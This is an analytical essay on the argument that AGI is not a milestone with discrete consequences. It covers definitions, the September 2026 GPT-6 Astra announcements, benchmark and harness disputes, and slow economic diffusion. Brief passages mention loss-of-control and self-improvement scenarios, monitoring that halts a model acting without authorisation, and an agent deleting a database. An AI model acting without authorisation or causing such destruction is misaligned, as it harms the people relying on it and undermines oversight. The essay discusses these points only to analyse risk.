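# The argument that AGI is not a milestone with discrete consequences

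## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and several of the largest AI companies give it as their goal. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay published on 1 May 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no "capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They think AGI marks no discontinuity in either the properties of AI systems or their effects on the world. They therefore call a company's announcement that it has built AGI, however defined, "not an actionable event", meaning that it gives businesses, developers and policymakers no new reason to act.

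Narayanan and Kapoor wrote just after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen and others were saying that AGI had arrived. Sceptics gave the standard reply that nobody agrees on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this true but irrelevant, because an event as momentous as AGI is supposed to be should be obvious without a definition. They granted that a more competent version of o3 would arguably count as AGI on some definitions, but expected that it would still fail at many ordinary jobs. They do not hold that AGI is impossible or that AI is unimportant.

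### AGI, thresholds and safety frameworks

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind defines it as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. This is a different test, because a system could do well on cognitive tasks without any employer using it. Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous", even though companies with a combined value of more than $1 trillion say they are racing towards AGI.

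A capability is what an AI system can do on a specified task. A capability threshold is a stated level of it, such as the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks built around such thresholds. Each company names the capabilities that worry it, tests its models for them, and sets out which safeguards it will add when a model reaches a threshold. Because the thresholds concern particular dangers, a company could stop using the term AGI and keep them all, so an argument against AGI as a milestone is not automatically an argument against safety frameworks. The essay's subtitle is broad enough to rule out any threshold with sudden effects, but the text leaves room for at least one exception, AI that improves itself.

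### The picture it opposes

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic case for a turning point in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell traces the idea from Good to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who speculated in 1993 that the transition might take a few hours, and then to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which it takes a few years. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two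 to ten years and to become so capable that any list of things AI cannot do will no longer hold.

The idea of AGI as a milestone also comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some people want a similar national effort for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a target because the explosion clearly showed that the project had succeeded, and because success had immediate effects, helping to end a war and reordering world politics. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, which they think would meet neither condition.

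### What "normal" means

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor follow up on their much longer *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had published two weeks earlier, on 15 April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, out of reach of the institutions that shaped earlier inventions. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. The forecast covers what they consider the median outcome, and they decline to predict beyond a certain horizon.

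Narayanan and Kapoor's largest comparison is with the industrial revolution. They make it in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk that they wrote with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and three of the people who wrote the rival scenario AI 2027. Machines now do far more physical work than people do, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could, in the long run, automate most cognitive tasks in the same way. They point out elsewhere that growth during the industrial revolution averaged under 3% a year. No single year was startling, but the growth transformed society because it continued for decades. So a technology can transform the world and still be normal in their sense, provided the change accumulates over time.

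A "normal" technology can still have unpredictable effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noted that AI companions and the delusions some users developed in long conversations with chatbots had surprised most observers, while the widespread AI election manipulation that many people forecast had not occurred. They also reduced their thesis to one causal claim, that a long chain of steps lies between an improvement in AI and its effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

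### Four meanings of "discrete consequences"

Much of the disagreement over AGI arises because people switch between four meanings of "sudden change". The first is a jump in capability, where a new system does far more than the trend in earlier systems would predict. The second is a jump in effects outside the laboratory, in output, wages, employment or the balance of power between states. The third is a jump in risk, where the chance of serious harm rises sharply, whether or not any harm has yet occurred. The fourth is a jump in what people should do, where a company or government at some point gains a reason to act differently.

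Sudden jumps in capability and large economic effects can occur separately. A language model that plays mediocre chess becomes superhuman at it once it can download and run a chess engine, an example that Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves. This is a large jump in capability with no effect on the economy. *AI 2027* represents nearly the reverse case. In the joint essay for Asterisk, its side predicts continuous progress, accelerating steeply once AI automates AI research, with radical effects within about a decade. Pointing out that no single model has broken the trend does not refute this prediction.

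The risks from AI can also change without a change in the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They wrote that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They meant their argument about slow adoption to apply to jobs and growth, not to criminal misuse.

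Reasons for action are even less closely tied to jumps in consequences. Doctors start treatment when blood pressure passes a chosen number, although the danger rises smoothly both below and above it. And a jump that nobody could detect or influence would give nobody a reason to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor deny all four for AGI. Each denial needs its own support. Ordinary growth figures, for instance, are relevant to sudden economic effects but barely to the other three questions.

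### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay and not a proof, but their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. No observable line marks AGI. Nothing comparable to an explosion separates the first AGI from the model that came before it. People have tried to define AGI by its impact on the world, by its inner workings and by its behaviour in tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor find all three kinds of definition unusable as a detector. Whether a given system transformed anything is a judgement that people can make only in retrospect.

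2. Economic effects come through slow diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits. Companies must turn a capability into products, train people to use them and reorganise work, while laws and norms catch up. For electricity, computing and the internet this took decades, and the authors expect the same of AI. Workers meanwhile move to tasks that machines do not yet do, so a system that beats people at today's work does not thereby cause sudden mass unemployment.

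3. Risk depends on the power people grant. Capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, belongs to an AI system. Power, the ability to change the world, comes from the access and authority that people give to it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which human control becomes infeasible. They add that businesses have strong commercial reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and that regulators can strengthen those reasons where necessary.

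4. AGI does not by itself bring runaway self-improvement. AI already carries out a significant part of AI research, yet the cost of computing, the need for data from real-world interaction and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas all limit the pace. Recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is also a separate matter from AGI. A system could meet a definition of AGI and be far from starting such a loop, or start one without meeting the definition.

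5. The first developer gains no lasting lead. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI systems, most of them in private companies where secrets do not keep. In 2025 the authors put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a head start of months counts for little, and the advantage goes to the country that puts AI to use most effectively.

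According to the argument, AGI is not a useful basis for decisions by businesses or governments. Businesses should test AI products carefully, one process at a time, and distrust any promise of a ready-made replacement for a worker. Governments should support the useful and safe adoption of AI, including the AI that already exists. A Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake, partly because nobody running it could tell when it had finished or how much more money it needed.

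The argument rejects four reasons people have given for treating AGI as a turning point: an economic shock, a loss of human control, a rapid move to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at any task), and dominance by whichever country gets there first. The premises about diffusion, power, self-improvement and proliferation respond to these reasons respectively. The premise about observability adds that even if one of the reasons held, reaching AGI would be a poor signal because people could not see when it happened.

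The claim about national advantage depends on the claim about diffusion, so diffusion matters more to the argument than its one place in the list suggests. If AI's benefits arrived in two years instead of thirty, a lead of several months might be worth a great deal. Because the argument works by elimination, it also depends on a complete list of candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of the essay, promising in a footnote to return to it.

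The essay allows that recursive self-improvement might prove possible and might produce some discontinuities in impact, and it recommends early-warning systems for that reason. Later statements differ somewhat on this point. The September 2025 guide maintains that its causal picture would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. By July 2026, the exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The newsletter post introducing the talk gives recursive self-improvement as the example.

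Narayanan and Kapoor seem to make a bigger concession in the joint essay in Asterisk. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, only faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if someone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". They reconcile this with their thesis by treating AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. On that view, nobody can finish building strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need long feedback from real use, and that feedback would set the pace of development. This saves the thesis, but part of the claim that no laboratory event will transform the world now rests on a view about what can be built in a laboratory. Nothing so far gives a reader who expects developers to build strong AGI by training alone a reason to accept that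 view.

### Who else holds related views

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, reached much the same conclusion two weeks earlier with a different argument. In *agi (disambiguation)* she traces how definitions of AGI have moved since the early 2000s, from machines with self-understanding towards whatever companies can measure and sell. She concludes that AGI works better as a shared faith and a badge of membership than as a technical milestone. She predicts that some company will declare AGI, that people will argue online about whether it counts, and that "the outside world will look basically the same as the day before". Narayanan and Kapoor described her essay as close to theirs in spirit and substance. But she emphasizes harms that are already accumulating and wants people to attend to them now. She compares AGI to the popular idea of a single climate tipping point, which she thinks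 makes people swing between complacency and doom while the damage mounts unevenly.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AGI as a research goal. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. For example, a shared word creates an illusion of agreement about goals, and researchers present a choice that depends on political or ethical values as a purely technical one. The paper recommends replacing the single vague goal with many specific ones and having a wider range of people choose them. This argument doesn't depend on how fast AI spreads. AGI could be a bad research goal and still have explosive effects if someone built it, or it could be a good goal and have slow effects.

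In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say they think both sides have the history wrong. They date the "Singularity", the supposed moment when technology transforms the human condition, to the industrial revolution, and consider it still under way. They class AI with markets and bureaucracies, as systems that condense an unmanageably complex society into summaries people can act on. These summaries always leave out information, and the omissions tend to favour some groups over others. They focus on who gains and who loses from AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask how fast its effects will arrive. Farrell had already complained in 2025 that the normal-technology view discusses social consequences but offers few specific arguments about what they will be.

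Farrell and Shalizi also report a conversation that complicates any claim that AGI has no sudden consequences. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing large numbers of expert officials would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway. One conversation proves little about why the cuts happened, but belief in an approaching milestone can plainly contribute to abrupt decisions, whether or not the milestone exists.

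The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender go furthest, rejecting the concept of AGI itself in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They call AGI a vague signifier that helps technology executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They connect the concept to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor are also suspicious of company announcements about AGI, which they warn companies have enormous incentives to make. Unlike Hanna and Bender, they expect general-purpose AI to keep improving and eventually to matter as much as electricity did.

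Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that AGI is not a milestone but does not rule out sudden change. In a 2026 essay, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". She argues that the term gave a useful direction when AI was far from it, but is useless now that the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She writes that people who expect a sharp change should name the specific development that would cause it. Her candidates include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human worker, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor accepted all of her criticism of the term, they would still need to address each of these candidates.

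## Whether anyone can tell that AGI has been reached

The argument's first premise is that no observable line separates AGI from the systems that came before it. Narayanan and Kapoor support this premise by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb and by reviewing attempts to define AGI. Since September 2026 there has also been a real case to test it against, because OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both said that AGI was here.

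### The atomic bomb as a contrast

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Observers could tell that it had worked without needing a definition of an atomic bomb. The bomb also depended on a physical threshold, since a chain reaction dies out in a small enough lump of plutonium but grows above a critical mass. Within a month, American aircraft had dropped two bombs on Japanese cities, and Japan surrendered days later. Narayanan and Kapoor call the visibility of the bomb's success "observability" and its rapid consequences "immediate impact".

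The contrast slightly overstates the bomb's immediate effect. Its effect on the war also depended on aircraft to carry it and a government willing to use it, so the explosion in the desert changed nothing by itself. It did show the people in charge that they had a new option. According to the argument about AGI, no test result could show anyone that they had gained a comparable option.

### Three kinds of definition

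Jasmine Sun has collected more than twenty definitions of AGI and related terms. Narayanan and Kapoor sort such definitions into three groups and find a flaw in each.

Some definitions of AGI are based on its impact, such as the test of economically valuable work in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a system that met this test would matter enormously, but they object that the test describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They therefore call it a "category error" to test for this kind of AGI in a laboratory.

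The medical example confuses permission with ability. A surgeon who loses her licence can no longer do the job, but she still has the skill, and one could likewise define AGI by what a system would do if people gave it the necessary access. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can simulate the mess of real workplaces closely enough to show in advance what a system would do there, and separating permission from ability does not remove that doubt. This second problem is a lack of evidence, which better tests could reduce.

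Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, sees another difficulty with the charter's wording. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). If she is right, a change in the labour market could in principle make a system AGI even if the system stayed the same.

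A second group of definitions depends on a system's internals, meaning whether it understands cause and effect, reasons, plans and picks up new skills as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they test behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers then build systems that pass the test without the humanlike internals it was meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because they care about AI's effects, and they expect large effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect.

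Most definitions belong to the third group and refer to behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. These definitions are flawed because developers optimise for any test that people take seriously, and can beat it without making anything useful. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also argues that a person who does well on an exam can usually do other things that the exam is meant to test for, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a careful scheme of levels in 2023 and rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI", but they did not specify which tasks should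 count, or how many a system must master to be general.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. AGI is supposed to matter because of its effects, and these depend on products, rules and working habits that don't exist on the day a model comes out. On that day, they say, it is still an open question whether the model will transform anything.

This claim is about timing, and it could be true even if AGI is very important. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008, after Lehman Brothers had collapsed, that a recession had begun in December 2007.

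### The example of o3

OpenAI's o3, the model that prompted the essay, had learned through trial and error to search the web and use software tools as part of its reasoning. The business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI", meaning it was superhuman at some things and poor at others. The more competent version that Narayanan and Kapoor imagined would still not learn from experience, because nothing it did for one user would change the model the next user used.

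They also guessed at why people who had used the same model disagreed so strongly. General ability turns into useful work at very different rates in different fields, and each person was probably thinking of a different field. Their example of a slow field was travel, where nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking trips.

Some of this is now out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed the model booking a tennis court while working on other jobs (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Whether AI learns from experience now depends on how learning is defined, because agents keep written notes and consult them later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad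 is a detail, provided that the system adapts to what its user needs. Someone who wants the model itself to change would say that the 2025 limit still applies.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Shortly before the release, according to Information Age, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Brockman ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left others to decide whether Astra met their own definition. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents benchmark results and safeguards but contains no claim that AGI has been reached.

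Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, who had called the Texas city of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang had a large stake in the claim. The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about the incentives behind such announcements was about companies that build models, but it applies equally to a supplier.

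Jensen Huang's September declaration that AGI had been reached was his third, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He did not define AGI then, though in March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company.

Brockman's remarks are stronger evidence for the first premise than Huang's are against it. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Although he announced the AGI era, he could not say which model had begun it. He said the system that crosses most people's threshold might be the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman described AGI at the briefing as having come in bits and pieces.

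### How Astra did on the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), starts from the position that no empirical test is generally accepted. The proposed tests differ widely. One requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Another, the Lovelace Test, requires it to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. For that test and Turing's, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also included ten tasks chosen by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

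The Society found another difficulty, which had not come up with o3. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. People who cite both achievements as evidence of AGI are combining the abilities of two systems.

The result that Brockman made most of came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model plays through a piece of software called a harness, which shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores:

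- 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

The amount of reasoning mattered as well. Across the settings that ARC Prize tried, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and never below 96.7% with the other. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July, when retaining and condensing an earlier model's reasoning tripled its score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Developers at Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, later used their own harness to get 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. If a score of 99.9% marked AGI, Anthropic had built AGI before OpenAI did, without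 anyone noticing.

The score measures a model together with the software around it, and someone has to decide how much of that software counts as part of the system. This is a different flaw from the one Narayanan and Kapoor find in benchmarks. OpenAI says that its settings did not specifically target the test, and the games are new to the player by design. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which makes 62.7% the relevant figure. Someone who cares about what customers can do with Astra would reasonably choose the other figure.

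ARC Prize still called Astra a "step-function change" in capability, though it declined to call it AGI. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier the same year. Other measures barely moved. In OpenAI's launch results, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's previous model scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was already on sale, scored 65.7. A person could cite ARC Prize's test to argue that AI had passed a threshold in September 2026, or the Intelligence Index to argue that little had changed.

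### Those who think AGI came earlier

A 2026 article in *Nature* called the problem of creating AGI solved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced AGI's arrival in 2023. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they did so because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality and skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could hardly put a sentence together.

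People who reject this view require more than breadth. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, used Astra and found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not.

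Informed people date AGI anywhere from several years ago to some time in the future, mostly because they define the term differently. More testing of Astra would not settle the disagreement. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, "we'll know it when we see it" has again failed as a criterion.

However, the case is weaker evidence than it seems. If Astra is not AGI but some later system will be, experts would have disagreed about Astra just as they did, and everyone might still recognize the later system as AGI. The events of September are evidence against the idea that the first system to meet some people's definition will settle whether AGI has been reached, but they don't show whether every future system will be equally disputable.

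### What the declaration changed

Huang posted during a holiday weekend, so American investors could first respond on Tuesday 8 September. According to Roytburg, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, SoftBank's rose 2%, and those of CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed the gains to the model, Astra, which he said had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year and so benefited the companies closest to it. His explanation doesn't depend on anyone having mentioned AGI. One day's prices can't prove his explanation, since investors were still assessing the launch itself.

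A flat reaction could also mean that investors had expected AGI all along. To test this, the economist Basil Halperin suggests checking real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes real rates up. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors believed in 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and he told Roytburg that Astra added very little. He also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields fall by just over 0.1 points on average in response to a major model release. Investors seem neither to have been surprised by AGI in September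 nor to have priced in explosive growth beforehand, though they could be wrong about what is coming.

Regulators had nothing to respond to, because a claim to have built AGI plays no part in the American or European procedures for evaluating models. In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before a broad release, and rules out any requirement for approval. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified benchmarks. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models since 2 August, but only once they are on the market, and an evaluation is triggered by poor documentation or an alert from its scientific panel. The Next Web, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), concluded that nobody had cleared Astra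 in either place.

When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under the company's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. The older agreement still shows that people can attach consequences to a label, however badly they have defined it. The September announcement was "not an actionable event" partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had already changed their contract.

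Astra's abilities led to more changes than the announcement did. OpenAI slowed the model's release in August, weeks before Brockman spoke of an AGI era, because of a specific ability it could test: Astra's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. At launch, OpenAI withheld the most advanced of those functions from the public and added monitoring that stops the model when it appears to be acting without authorisation. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

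### The objection from vagueness

AGI could matter even if no model is clearly the first to reach it, because a blurred boundary can separate two very different states. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, yet the difference matters to almost everything a society does. Inferring that there is no real difference because there is no sharp boundary is a mistake that philosophers have studied since antiquity as the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating this step one could conclude that a single grain is a heap as well. Lawmakers often deal with continuous change by setting a cutoff, such as letting people vote at 18 even though their judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday.

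Narayanan and Kapoor ask why a momentous milestone wouldn't be obvious, which comes close to a crude version of the premise, that any momentous milestone would be obvious. The objection succeeds against that version, because adulthood is momentous but its beginning is not obvious.

A better reply is that AI's abilities are uneven. A voting age works because anyone can check a person's age, and because most of the abilities that matter grow with it. People who disagree about whether a 17-year-old is an adult still agree that a 30-year-old is further along, but they don't agree on how to rank AI systems. In OpenAI's own results, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of professional tasks by 41.4% to 31.4% but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 57.2% to 65.0%. Astra also solves nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics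 benchmark. "More general than" has no settled meaning for systems like these, so a legislator would have no agreed way to date the arrival of AGI.

Uneven abilities make AGI hard to define, but they are much less of a problem for setting a regulatory threshold. A legislator can pick one ability that worries her and set a threshold for it, even if researchers disagree about general intelligence. She doesn't need a regulation that fits every definition of AGI, which Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American nobody could write. Where such a threshold would be useful is a separate question.

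The unevenness of AI's abilities may also be temporary. If AI came to exceed people at every cognitive task, including those an eight-year-old finds trivial, the order in which it gained those abilities would stop mattering, and disputes about its internals would have little practical importance to anyone whose job was affected. People could then tell that AGI had been reached, even if they couldn't say exactly when. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the world would have changed gradually along the way, but that claim about the speed of effects needs its own evidence.

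The first premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. A business or a government can learn very little from an announcement of AGI that it could not learn from the model's test results and its record in use. This does not show that AGI would be safe or ordinary. If AGI is dangerous, the difficulty of recognizing it is a reason to prepare earlier, because a government that waits for experts to agree that AGI has arrived could still be waiting after the effects have begun.

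## How long a new capability takes to change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that AI changes the economy through diffusion, which takes decades. If they are right, a company could build AGI and the economy would look much the same a year later. They support the premise with a general account of how technologies spread and one main precedent, the electrification of factories. There are also about four years of evidence on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

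### From a model to reorganised work

Theories of how technologies spread usually separate invention, innovation and diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology* defines invention as developing new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation as building products with them. Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when people learn to use the products, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he followed software engineering through all four stages.

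Language models first became good at writing code, but a programmer using a model that only produces text has to copy its answers into a project by hand. So companies built coding agents, products that open a project's files, edit them and run the tests. This second stage can go only as fast as developers can turn a model that usually works into a reliable product.

Early users then had to learn how to work with these agents. Many started with "vibe coding", describing a program and accepting more or less whatever the AI writes. They found that this works poorly for software a business relies on, and developed more careful methods. Training and practice take time even when the product is free. Safety requirements slow early adoption further wherever a mistake could injure someone. When Narayanan presented *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank conference, his example was self-driving cars,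 which took decades. Developers needed experience on real roads to improve the cars, but could only safely put them there a little at a time.

Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage, and said in July that it had not really started, even in software. He speculated that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without filling them with bugs, it might make little sense for billions of people to share one piece of software. Each team could have its own, and many software companies might no longer be needed. Companies would first have to decide who maintains these programs and who is responsible when one fails.

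Law can delay adaptation for a long time. Some regulations prohibit productive uses of AI, often for good reasons, and legislators would have to rewrite them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

The software example also shows why a large improvement in one task can have a small effect on a whole job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and testing, installing and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a three-week project would still take two weeks. He thinks the other parts of the job are, if anything, growing. This limit applies only as long as AI can't do those parts too.

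### The electrification of factories

The economist Paul David gave the standard account of this precedent, the slow electrification of American factories, in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920.

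A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts that ran through the building and drove the machines by belts. Owners had to place machines near the shafts, and often built upwards to keep the shafts short. When electricity came, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

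Narayanan argues that electricity failed as a drop-in replacement for steam. He expects AI agents that companies advertise as replacements for whole workers to fail in the same way.

But electrification was delayed partly because, as David stressed, it did not pay to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. The industries that electrified first were growing ones, which were building new factories anyway. This obstacle matters much less for AI, because a law firm can use AI on the computers it already owns. The firm still has to retrain people, divide up the work differently and decide how to check the results, which resembles what factory owners had to do. The precedent is therefore good evidence that reorganising around a new technology takes much longer than buying it, but weak evidence that reorganising around AI will take forty years.

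### Reliability and capability

A company that wants to leave an AI agent unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds and whether it consistently succeeds at the same tasks. An agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can assign it those tasks and keep people on the others. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time, which would make it nearly useless for unattended work. Narayanan said in the keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished these two cases.

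Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered 165 questions that required browsing the web and working with files, and handled 26 simulated customer-service requests to an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random, or changed the format of the data. Each agent also rated its confidence in its work.

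The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three parts:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task. For results, the formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.
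- Robustness is the proportion of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request.

The researchers report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster such as a deleted database.

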